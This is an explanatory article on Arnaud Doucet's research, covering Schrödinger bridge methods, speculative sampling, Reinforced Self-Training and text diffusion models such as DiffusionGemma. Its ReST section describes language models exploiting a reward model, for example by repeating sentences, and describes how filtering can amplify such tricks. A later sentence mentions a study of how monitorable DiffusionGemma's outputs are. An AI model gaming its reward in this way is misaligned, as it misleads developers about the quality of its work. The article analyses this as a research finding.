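De Bortoli, Heng and colleagues (2021), in *Diffusion Schrödinger Bridge with Applications to Score-Based Generative Modeling*, turned this observation into an algorithm. The other two authors were James Thornton and Doucet. The algorithm alternates between two neural networks:

- Simulate the forward process from the data, and train the backward network to reverse it.
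- Simulate the backward process from noise, and train the forward network to reverse that.

The first backward network is an ordinary diffusion model, and later rounds correct the errors caused by stopping the noising early. For successive points x and x′ on a simulated path, the backward network learns to predict x′ + F(x) − F(x′) from x′, where F(x) is the average position one forward step after x. This requires only the latest forward network, whereas computing each reversal from scores would require keeping every earlier score network. Francisco Vargas and colleagues independently proposed a similar algorithm at the same time, using Gaussian processes instead of neural networks.

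In a two-dimensional test with 20 short steps, a single round failed to reproduce the data, but repeated rounds succeeded. On handwritten digits, image quality improved over eight rounds with as few as 12 steps. The algorithm also generated faces of 32 by 32 pixels, or 3,072 dimensions, with 50 steps, and turned handwritten letters into digits. De Bortoli and colleagues wrote that the algorithm did not yet match the best image generators, and that making T very small still reduced quality.

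The same paper contains what its authors called the first theoretical result on the convergence of ordinary diffusion models. Running the noising for longer shrinks one part of their error bound but can increase another, which comes from the network's errors and the step size. The bound assumes that the network's error stays below a fixed limit everywhere, which they acknowledged was a strong condition.

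The algorithm needs fewer steps per sample but much more training, because every round simulates complete paths and trains another network. The networks' errors also carry over from one round to the next. In a 50-dimensional Gaussian test, where the exact bridge is known, the 2021 paper's small network could not recover the variance, though a larger one did. In *Diffusion Schrödinger Bridge Matching*, Shi, De Bortoli and colleagues (2023) found that the algorithm's estimate of the covariance between start and end became inaccurate as the rounds went on.

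### Bridge matching

Shi and colleagues, again including Doucet, replaced proportional fitting with a procedure that keeps both end distributions fixed in principle. The Schrödinger bridge is the only process with the right start and end distributions that also meets two further conditions. It must be Markov, meaning that its next move depends only on its present position, and between any given start and end it must behave like the reference process. The new procedure, iterative Markovian fitting, enforces these last two conditions in turn:

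1. Pair starting points with end points, at random in the first round.
2. Connect each pair by a random path drawn from the reference process. For Brownian motion of variance σ² and T = 1, the position at time t is (1 − t)x₀ + t x₁ + σ√(t(1 − t)) ε.
3. Train a network to predict the velocity needed to reach the end point, (x₁ − xₜ)/(1 − t), from xₜ and t alone.
4. Follow the predicted velocities from the starting points, with noise, and use the new end points as the next pairing.

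The network does not receive the intended end point, so it learns an average direction, and many paths end somewhere other than where step 2 would have taken them. The new pairs tend to be closer to those of the bridge. Adding one intermediate time to the two-state example shows the effect. With random pairing, paths from A to A have probability 0.350. Redrawing the end from the intermediate state alone raises this to 0.401, and further rounds raise it to 0.427 and then 0.441, approaching the same limit of 0.467. The probability of ending in A stays at 0.7 throughout.

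With neural networks, the end distribution is only approximately right, and the error builds up if training always runs forwards. Shi and colleagues therefore alternated forward and backward networks here too. In the 50-dimensional Gaussian test, the average divergence from the true bridge was 0.0098, against 0.0328 for the 2021 algorithm. When they turned images of letters into digits, image quality no longer deteriorated during training, and the run time was about 30% shorter. In two dimensions, however, a rival method that computed optimal pairings within small batches of data was more accurate.

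Peluchetti (2023) independently developed the same procedure in *Diffusion Bridge Mixture Transports, Schrödinger Bridge Problems and Generative Modeling*, and Shi and colleagues credit him with the first proof that it converges to the bridge. *Exponential Convergence Guarantees for Iterative Markovian Fitting* (2025) added results on how fast it converges.

### Schrödinger Bridge Flow

Bridge matching still trained networks at length in every round and stored generated samples between rounds. De Bortoli, Korshunova and colleagues (2024), in *Schrödinger Bridge Flow for Unpaired Data Translation*, removed the separate rounds. They train a bridge-matching model once on random pairs, then keep adjusting it, generating fresh pairs from the current model for each small update. In its idealised form, each update moves only a fraction α of the way to the next round's result:

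new process = (1 − α) × current process + α × result of a full round.

Setting α to 1 gives the 2023 procedure, and De Bortoli and colleagues proved that the idealised version converges to the bridge for any α above 0 and up to 1. A single network can also handle both directions, with an extra input that selects the direction.

They compared the versions on two image translation tasks, one with digits and one with animals. They measured image quality with the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares statistics of generated and real images. To measure how much each image changed from the input, they used squared pixel distance for the digits and a perceptual measure for the animals. Lower is better on all three measures.

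| Training | Letters to digits: quality | Change from input | Wild animals to cats: quality | Change from input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial model, two networks | 6.02 | 0.564 | 25.97 | 0.589 |
| Separate rounds, two networks | 5.25 | 0.345 | 25.41 | 0.485 |
| Continuous updates, two networks | 4.28 | 0.368 | 28.75 | 0.487 |
| Continuous updates, one network | 4.39 | 0.387 | 26.58 | 0.482 |

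All three kinds of further training kept the output closer to the input. Continuous updates produced better images of digits but slightly worse images of cats than separate rounds did, though De Bortoli and colleagues warned that the quality scores are unreliable here, partly because the animal test sets have fewer than 500 images each. The clearer advantage of continuous updates is a simpler algorithm with fewer settings to tune. The noise level in the reference process must still be chosen carefully, since too little noise gives poor images and too much gives blurred ones that resemble the input less.

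Training still requires simulating the model. Pairing points optimally within small batches avoids simulation, but the theoretical error bound shrinks only as B^(−1/(2d)) for batches of size B in d dimensions. In 50 dimensions, increasing the batch size from 100 to 10,000 reduces the bound by less than 5%.

### The link to annealed importance sampling

In a 2022 paper with Will Grathwohl, Alexander Matthews and Heiko Strathmann, Doucet applied diffusion models to a problem left from his earlier work on SMC samplers, which was how to choose the artificial backward density. Annealed importance sampling also uses such a density. In the earlier work, he and his co-authors had shown that the estimate of the normalising constant, such as p(y), is least noisy when the backward density is the exact time reversal of the sampler's own moves, but nobody could compute that reversal for useful samplers.

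Reversing a diffusion requires its score, which a neural network can learn. Doucet and colleagues trained a network to estimate this score for samplers that follow the gradient of the log target density and add Gaussian noise. Errors in the network increase the variance of the estimated normalising constant but do not bias it. In a 20-dimensional test that moved a Gaussian from mean 0 to mean 10 in every coordinate, their estimate of the log normalising constant was much closer to the true value than that of ordinary annealed importance sampling, which used the same moves. The four authors are listed alphabetically and state that they contributed equally.

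Diffusion methods can also draw samples from a posterior distribution directly. In their 2023 overview, Heng and colleagues present them as alternatives to MCMC and SMC, but note that the convergence results depend on assumptions about the score error that are hard to verify.

Other researchers have since combined Schrödinger bridges with particle filters. *BRIDGETWIST* (Li, Qu and Liu, 2026) sends a set of particles through a trained bridge. It weights each particle by how well its predicted end point matches a condition, such as the intact part of a damaged photograph, and then resamples. The bridge does not need retraining for each new task.

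### Speculative sampling for diffusion models

Another way to speed up generation is to call the trained model fewer times in sequence, without changing it. In *Accelerated Diffusion Models via Speculative Sampling*, De Bortoli, Galashov and colleagues (2025) adapted a technique from language models in which a fast draft model generates several steps ahead and the full model checks them all at once.

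Their simplest draft uses the full network instead of a second model. It calls the network once and reuses the resulting direction for the next several steps, up to 20 in their robotics test. The full network then evaluates all the drafted positions in parallel. At each step, the draft and the full model specify Gaussians with the same standard deviation but different means. The program accepts a drafted position y with probability min{1, q(y)/p(y)}, where p is the draft's density and q is the full model's. At the first rejection, it replaces y with its mirror image about the midpoint between the two means, discards the rest of the draft and starts a new one.

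Suppose the draft's mean is 0, the full model's mean is 0.5 and σ is 1. A drafted value of −0.6 has a 65% chance of acceptance, and if it is rejected, the program uses 1.1 instead. The draft proposes low values too often, and the reflections move enough of them to the high side to give exactly the full model's distribution. With these settings, the program accepts about 80% of drafted values on average, the highest rate any exact method could achieve. The reflection technique comes from theoretical work on MCMC that uses pairs of linked chains, much like those in Doucet's 2018 paper on removing bias.

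On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, the full model took 100 sequential calls per image and reached a quality score of 2.45, where lower is better. Speculative sampling needed about 39 calls for a score of 2.35. A looser acceptance test cut this to 35 calls with a score of 2.34, but the method then no longer samples exactly from the full model. Running the full model for only 30 steps gave a score of 4.32 at best. In a simulated task where a robot pushes a block into position, speculative sampling cut the calls from 100 to about 27 with no loss of performance.

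In these figures, a parallel batch counts as one call. The method reduces waiting time but not total computation, and it needs more memory. De Bortoli and colleagues noted that diffusion models already make good use of parallel hardware, so the practical gain may be smaller than for language models. *Accelerating Diffusion Sampling via Speculative Draft Trees* (2026) builds on the method with branching drafts.

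### Lectures

In 2024 Doucet received the fifth Akaike Memorial Lecture Award, which the Institute of Statistical Mathematics and the Japanese Federation of Statistical Science Associations give every two years. He spoke in Tokyo on 2 September on "Schrödinger Bridges - Computation and Applications", with Christophe Andrieu and Sumeetpal Singh as discussants. According to the Institute of Statistical Mathematics' *The 5th Akaike Memorial Lecture Award*, 103 people attended in person and 180 online. Later that year he gave the Breiman Lecture at NeurIPS, also on Schrödinger bridges. In 2025 graduate students at his former university in Vancouver, the University of British Columbia, chose him to give the *van Eeden seminar* (2025), again on Schrödinger bridges.

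## Work on language models at Google DeepMind, 2022 to 2026

While working on diffusion models for images, Doucet also worked on diffusion for text and on Reinforced Self-Training (ReST), which improves an ordinary language model by training it on the best of its own outputs. Google DeepMind used text diffusion in DiffusionGemma, which it released in 2026. The published credits do not list him as a core contributor to ReST or DiffusionGemma.

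### Reinforced Self-Training

An ordinary language model is autoregressive, meaning that it generates text from left to right, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Supervised training uses inputs x paired with human-written outputs y and minimises the loss L(x, y) = −log π(y | x), where π(y | x) is the probability the model gives to y given x. The model learns to imitate these examples, whether or not people would rate them highly.

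Reinforcement learning from human feedback adds a reward model, a second network that predicts how people would rate an output. The usual algorithms work online, so the language model must keep generating new outputs as it changes, and the reward model must score them all. Gulcehre, Paine and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforced Self-Training (ReST) for Language Modeling*, reduced this cost by generating outputs in large batches and using each batch several times. Their method alternates between two steps:

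- Grow: generate many outputs for each input, score them with the reward model, and add them to the human-written examples to form a data set D.
- Improve: fine-tune the model on the examples in D whose reward R(x, y) is above a threshold τ. Then raise τ and repeat on the same data.

Each Improve step minimises the filtered loss

J(θ) = E_D { 1[R(x, y) > τ] × L(x, y; θ) },

where θ stands for the model's weights, E_D is the average over D, and 1[...] equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise.

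Suppose a model produces four translations of a sentence equally often, with rewards of 0.60, 0.75, 0.85 and 0.96. The average is 0.79. A threshold of 0.8 keeps the last two, and a model that imitated them perfectly would average 0.905. A threshold of 0.95 keeps only the best one. Each increase in the threshold leaves better but fewer examples, so Gulcehre and colleagues lowered the learning rate at each step to limit overfitting. A new Grow step then starts from the improved model. The filter gives each output a weight of 0 or 1, and raising the threshold in stages resembles the gradual tempering in an SMC sampler.

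Doucet is one of the paper's fourteen authors but not one of the eight marked as core contributors. The last author is Nando de Freitas, his co-editor on the 2001 book about particle filters. RAFT, a closely related method that Hanze Dong and colleagues proposed in the same year, amounts to ReST with a single Improve step after each Grow step.

### Rewards and human ratings

Gulcehre and colleagues tested ReST on machine translation, where good reward models already existed. On IWSLT 2014, a German-to-English data set, they used a small translation model and generated 100 translations of each sentence per Grow step. The average rewards, on a scale from 0 to 100, were:

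| Training | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Supervised | 70.9 |
| Online reinforcement learning | 71.6 |
| ReST, one Grow step, no filtering | 71.9 |
| ReST, one Grow and four Improve steps | 77.8 |
| ReST, two Grow and three Improve steps | 83.1 |

Training on the model's own outputs without filtering added only one point, so nearly all of the gain came from the filter. Online learning used 24 million samples, while ReST used 16 million with one Grow step and 32 million with two, so ReST's one-step score of 77.8 is the fairer one to compare with online learning's 71.6. The online method also lost nearly 8 points on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, while ReST's BLEU score did not change. This suggests that the online method had begun to exploit the reward model, though the comparison covers only one online algorithm, PPO.

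Human raters then scored translations from 0 to 6. They rated every version of ReST above supervised training, but ranked the versions differently from the reward model. A second Grow step raised the reward further, but human ratings were higher after only one. The reward score of 83.1 is therefore no evidence that people would prefer those translations to the ones that scored 77.8.

Repeating a sentence sometimes raised the reward model's score, regardless of the translation's quality. The model's scores also varied widely for translations that people rated 3 or lower, probably because it was trained mostly on good translations.

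ReST can amplify such flaws because it selects for them. Suppose 1% of a model's outputs use a trick that always passes the filter, and 10% of the other outputs pass. The trick then makes up about 9% of the filtered data. If the model learns to imitate that data exactly, a second round with the same filter raises the share to about half. Keeping human-written examples in the training data slows this, and developers can inspect each batch before training on it. Gulcehre and colleagues suggested collecting new human ratings between Grow steps and retraining the reward model on them, but left this for future work.

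### Later self-training methods

One way to avoid a flawed reward model is to choose tasks that a program can check. *Beyond Human Data* (Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues, 2023), which Doucet did not co-author, did this four months later with a variant called ReST-EM. ReST-EM keeps a mathematics solution if its final answer is correct, and a computer program if it passes its tests. The reward is either 0 or 1, so raising the threshold has no effect and each round needs only one Improve step.

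They made two other changes, leaving human-written solutions out of the training data and retraining the original model, instead of the latest one, in every round. Retraining the original model gave similar results on the target task and much better results on other tasks. With Google's PaLM 2 models, which were far larger than the translation models, training on filtered outputs improved results more than training on human solutions did. The gains faded after a couple of rounds, probably because the model was overfitting to a few thousand problems. Checking answers can also let through solutions that reach the right answer by faulty reasoning.

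*ReST-RL* (Zhoubian, Zhang and Tang, 2025) combined the filter with online reinforcement learning. It used GRPO, an algorithm that samples a group of answers to one question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The model learns almost nothing when all the answers get the same reward, so *ReST-RL* drops questions whose answers score alike. For the remaining questions, it uses the opening lines of the best solutions as extra starting points. The model writes new endings from there and learns from their rewards, whereas ReST would have trained it to copy the whole solution.

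### Discrete diffusion in continuous time

Diffusion is a different way to generate text, in which the model works on many tokens at once. The models in the previous section add Gaussian noise to numbers, but this noise can't be added directly to words. In 2022 Doucet co-wrote two papers, *Continuous diffusion for categorical data* and *Categorical SDEs with simplex diffusion*, that get around this by representing words as points in a continuous space. Discrete diffusion instead keeps the words as they are and adds noise by masking them or replacing them with other words.

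Early discrete models added noise in a fixed number of steps and learned to reverse only those steps. Campbell, Benton and colleagues (2022), in *A Continuous Time Framework for Discrete Denoising Models*, let changes happen at any moment. Doucet is the last author, and the paper lists his affiliation as Oxford, not DeepMind. The noising process has a rate Rₜ(a, b), the expected number of jumps from a to b per unit of time. The reverse process has the rate

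R̂ₜ(b, a) = Rₜ(a, b) × qₜ(a) / qₜ(b),

where qₜ is the distribution of the noisy data at time t. If a has probability 0.8 and b has 0.2, and the noise moves a to b and b to a at rate 1, the reverse process jumps from b to a at rate 4 and from a to b at rate 0.25. The ratio of probabilities does the job of the score in an ordinary diffusion model, pushing samples towards more probable values. Nobody knows qₜ, so a neural network learns to predict the original value from the noisy one, and a formula converts its predictions into reverse rates.

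Each position in a sequence receives noise independently, and two positions never change at the same instant. This keeps the calculation manageable. A tune of 256 notes with 129 possible values each has 129²⁵⁶ possible states, but only 32,768 of them are one jump away from any given state.

Simulating every jump separately would be slow, so Campbell and colleagues used tau-leaping, a technique from chemical physics. It holds the rates fixed for a short interval and then applies all of that interval's jumps together. Longer intervals need fewer calls to the network but cause more errors. To reduce these errors, the team added corrector steps, which use the rate R + R̂ and leave qₜ unchanged, much as an MCMC move does in an SMC sampler.

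On CIFAR-10, corrector steps improved the Fréchet Inception Distance from 8.10 to 3.74, with 1,000 network calls in both cases. The best earlier discrete method scored 7.34, and two continuous diffusion models scored 3.17 and 2.20. The framework also did slightly better than the earlier method at completing melodies. Campbell and colleagues did not test it on text.

### Masked diffusion

Shi, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Simplified and Generalized Masked Diffusion for Discrete Data*, applied the continuous-time approach to text. Jiaxin Shi (not the Shi who was first author of the 2023 bridge-matching paper) and Kehang Han contributed equally, and Doucet is the fourth of five authors, all at Google DeepMind. In their model, the noise replaces tokens with a mask. Let αₜ be the probability that a token is still visible at time t, falling from 1 to 0. Going backwards from t to an earlier time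 s, the program reveals each masked token with probability (αₛ − αₜ) / (1 − αₜ), and a revealed token no longer changes. If αₜ = 1 − t, going from t = 0.5 to s = 0.4 reveals a fifth of the masked tokens on average.

Their main result is a simple training loss:

L = ∫₀¹ [−αₜ′ / (1 − αₜ)] × E{ sum over masked tokens of −log μ(correct token) } dt,

where αₜ′ is the rate of change of αₜ and μ is the probability the network gives to the correct token. With αₜ = 1 − t, the weight in square brackets is 1/t. Suppose t is 0.2 and the noise has hidden two words of a ten-word sentence. If the network gives the correct words probabilities of 0.5 and 0.25, their losses add up to 2.08, and the weight of 5 turns this into 10.4. The weight scales the loss on the hidden words up to the length of the whole sentence. Averaged over all times and maskings, the loss is an upper bound on −log p(x), where p(x) is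 the probability the model gives to the sentence.

With masking, computing the 2022 loss fully took one network call per token, and the faster random estimate was noisy. The new loss needs a single call. With the same network on CIFAR-10, it reduced the bits needed to encode each pixel value from 3.52 to 2.75. Two other groups, led by Jingyang Ou and Subham Sahoo, derived similar losses at about the same time.

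Shi and colleagues' smaller model predicted text better than earlier discrete diffusion models of its size on all five test sets, and better than OpenAI's GPT-2 on four, though GPT-2 had different training data. In a comparison with identical data and nearly identical networks, the autoregressive model performed better than the masked one. It reached 30% on a common-sense test after 50,000 training steps, while the masked model needed 200,000. Shi and colleagues suggested that an autoregressive model can use its capacity better because it learns only one order of generation, whereas a masked model must be able to fill the gaps in any order.

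Revealing several tokens at once causes another problem. Suppose two masked words should be either "New York" or "Los Angeles", with equal probability. If the program draws the words independently, half of its answers will be "New Angeles" or "Los York". Revealing one word first avoids the error but takes an extra step. These conflicts matter most at the start, when little is visible, so Shi and colleagues revealed fewer tokens per step early in generation. On small ImageNet pictures, this improved the Fréchet Inception Distance from 70 to 17 with the same 256 steps. *Self-Speculative Masked Diffusions* (2025), by Doucet, De Bortoli, Jiaxin Shi and others, applied speculative sampling to these models and made generation about twice as fast.

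### DiffusionGemma

DiffusionGemma is a much larger text diffusion model, which Google DeepMind released in 2026 as an experiment, with weights that anyone can download. According to the DiffusionGemma Team's *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (2026), the developers made it by fine-tuning Gemma 4, an autoregressive model with 25.2 billion parameters, of which about 3.8 billion are active for any one token. This took less than 10% of the number of tokens used to train Gemma 4. The mathematics follows the continuous-time approach, and the report cites the 2022 paper along with later work. The noise is uniform instead of masked, meaning that it replaces tokens with random ones from the vocabulary. Generation works as follows:

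1. Fill a block with 256 random tokens.
2. Predict all 256 original tokens at once, using the prompt, any earlier blocks and the whole current block.
3. Keep the predictions with the least uncertainty, up to a fixed total, and replace the other tokens with new random ones.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the predictions are confident and have stopped changing, or for at most 48 rounds.
5. Fix the block and start the next one.

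Unlike a masked model, DiffusionGemma can revise a token it kept in an earlier round, as long as the block is unfinished. A block takes about 12 rounds on average.

An autoregressive model serving one user leaves much of a graphics processor's capacity unused, because the chip spends most of its time loading the model's weights for each new token. DiffusionGemma does far more computation each time it loads its weights. In a test on one Nvidia H100, a pass took 13.56 milliseconds and produced 19.74 tokens on average, or 1,456 tokens a second. A second training stage, which combines reinforcement learning with training the model to finish in fewer rounds, raised the output per pass from about 5 tokens to nearly 20.

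The speed costs accuracy. Because DiffusionGemma can still write one token at a time, the developers could test the same weights both ways. These scores are for the versions that reason before answering:

| Test | DiffusionGemma, in blocks | DiffusionGemma, token by token | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026 (competition mathematics) | 69.1 | 84.2 | 88.3 |
| GPQA Diamond (advanced science) | 73.2 | 79.8 | 82.3 |
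| LiveCodeBench v6 (programming) | 69.1 | 71.4 | 77.1 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 96.3 | 96.6 | 96.7 |
| Tau2 Telecom (customer service) | 28.1 | 33.8 | 43.0 |
| Tokens per second | 1,479 | 204 | 303 |

The speed given for Gemma 4 includes its own form of speculative decoding. In competition mathematics, most of the loss appears only when DiffusionGemma writes in blocks. In programming, most of it remains when the model writes token by token, so the fine-tuning seems to have caused more of the loss there. The developers cite the short fine-tuning, the emphasis on speed and the model's unusually brief reasoning as reasons for the loss. DiffusionGemma also occasionally gets stuck repeating a word. Its speed advantage shrinks as more people share a chip, and Gemma 4 produces more in total beyond about 32 simultaneous requests.

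In a separate study, researchers found that DiffusionGemma was about as easy to monitor through its outputs as Gemma 4, although it does more of its computation in a form that people cannot read directly.

### The fine-tuning toolkit and the Sudoku test

*DiffusionGemma Technical Report* lists Doucet under "Finetuning framework" with ten other people, including De Bortoli and Andrew Campbell. The framework helps outside developers adapt the model to their own data. It builds on Hackable Diffusion, an open-source toolbox for building and studying diffusion models, which lists Doucet and Romuald Elie as "sponsors", separately from its five authors. The credits do not describe what Doucet did in either role.

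Each training example consists of a prompt and one or more blocks of text. The program adds noise to one randomly chosen block and trains the model to restore it, given the prompt and the blocks before it. The training objective also includes an ordinary next-token loss over the whole sequence. To save memory, developers can use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small correction to each weight matrix. The correction is the product of two thin matrices, so for a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix, a rank-8 correction has 16,000 trainable numbers instead of a million. The developers ran the LoRA version on two Nvidia A100 processors.

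Their main example was Sudoku. According to a Google developer guide, every digit depends on others across the grid, so a model that writes from left to right must commit to early cells before filling in later ones. DiffusionGemma can adjust the whole grid together. Before fine-tuning, it solved none of the test puzzles and used about 41 rounds per attempt. After fine-tuning with rank 8, it solved 84.4% in about 11 rounds. This compares the same model before and after training, so it demonstrates the toolkit but does not show that diffusion beats a left-to-right model trained on the same puzzles.

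### Present work and public statements

On his home page, Doucet writes that he is still very interested in Monte Carlo methods but now focuses on generative modelling. In November 2025 he advertised for a student researcher to work on "Multimodal Diffusions for science" at DeepMind in London, with him, De Bortoli, Jiaxin Shi, Kevin Li and Arthur Gretton.

The advertisement is pinned to Doucet's feed on the social network Bluesky. From December 2024 to November 2025 he mostly shared papers, lecture slides, jobs and events there, and he once reposted an editorial titled "Why academia is sleepwalking into self-destruction". None of his posts or reposts from that period expresses a view on AI alignment, risk or governance.
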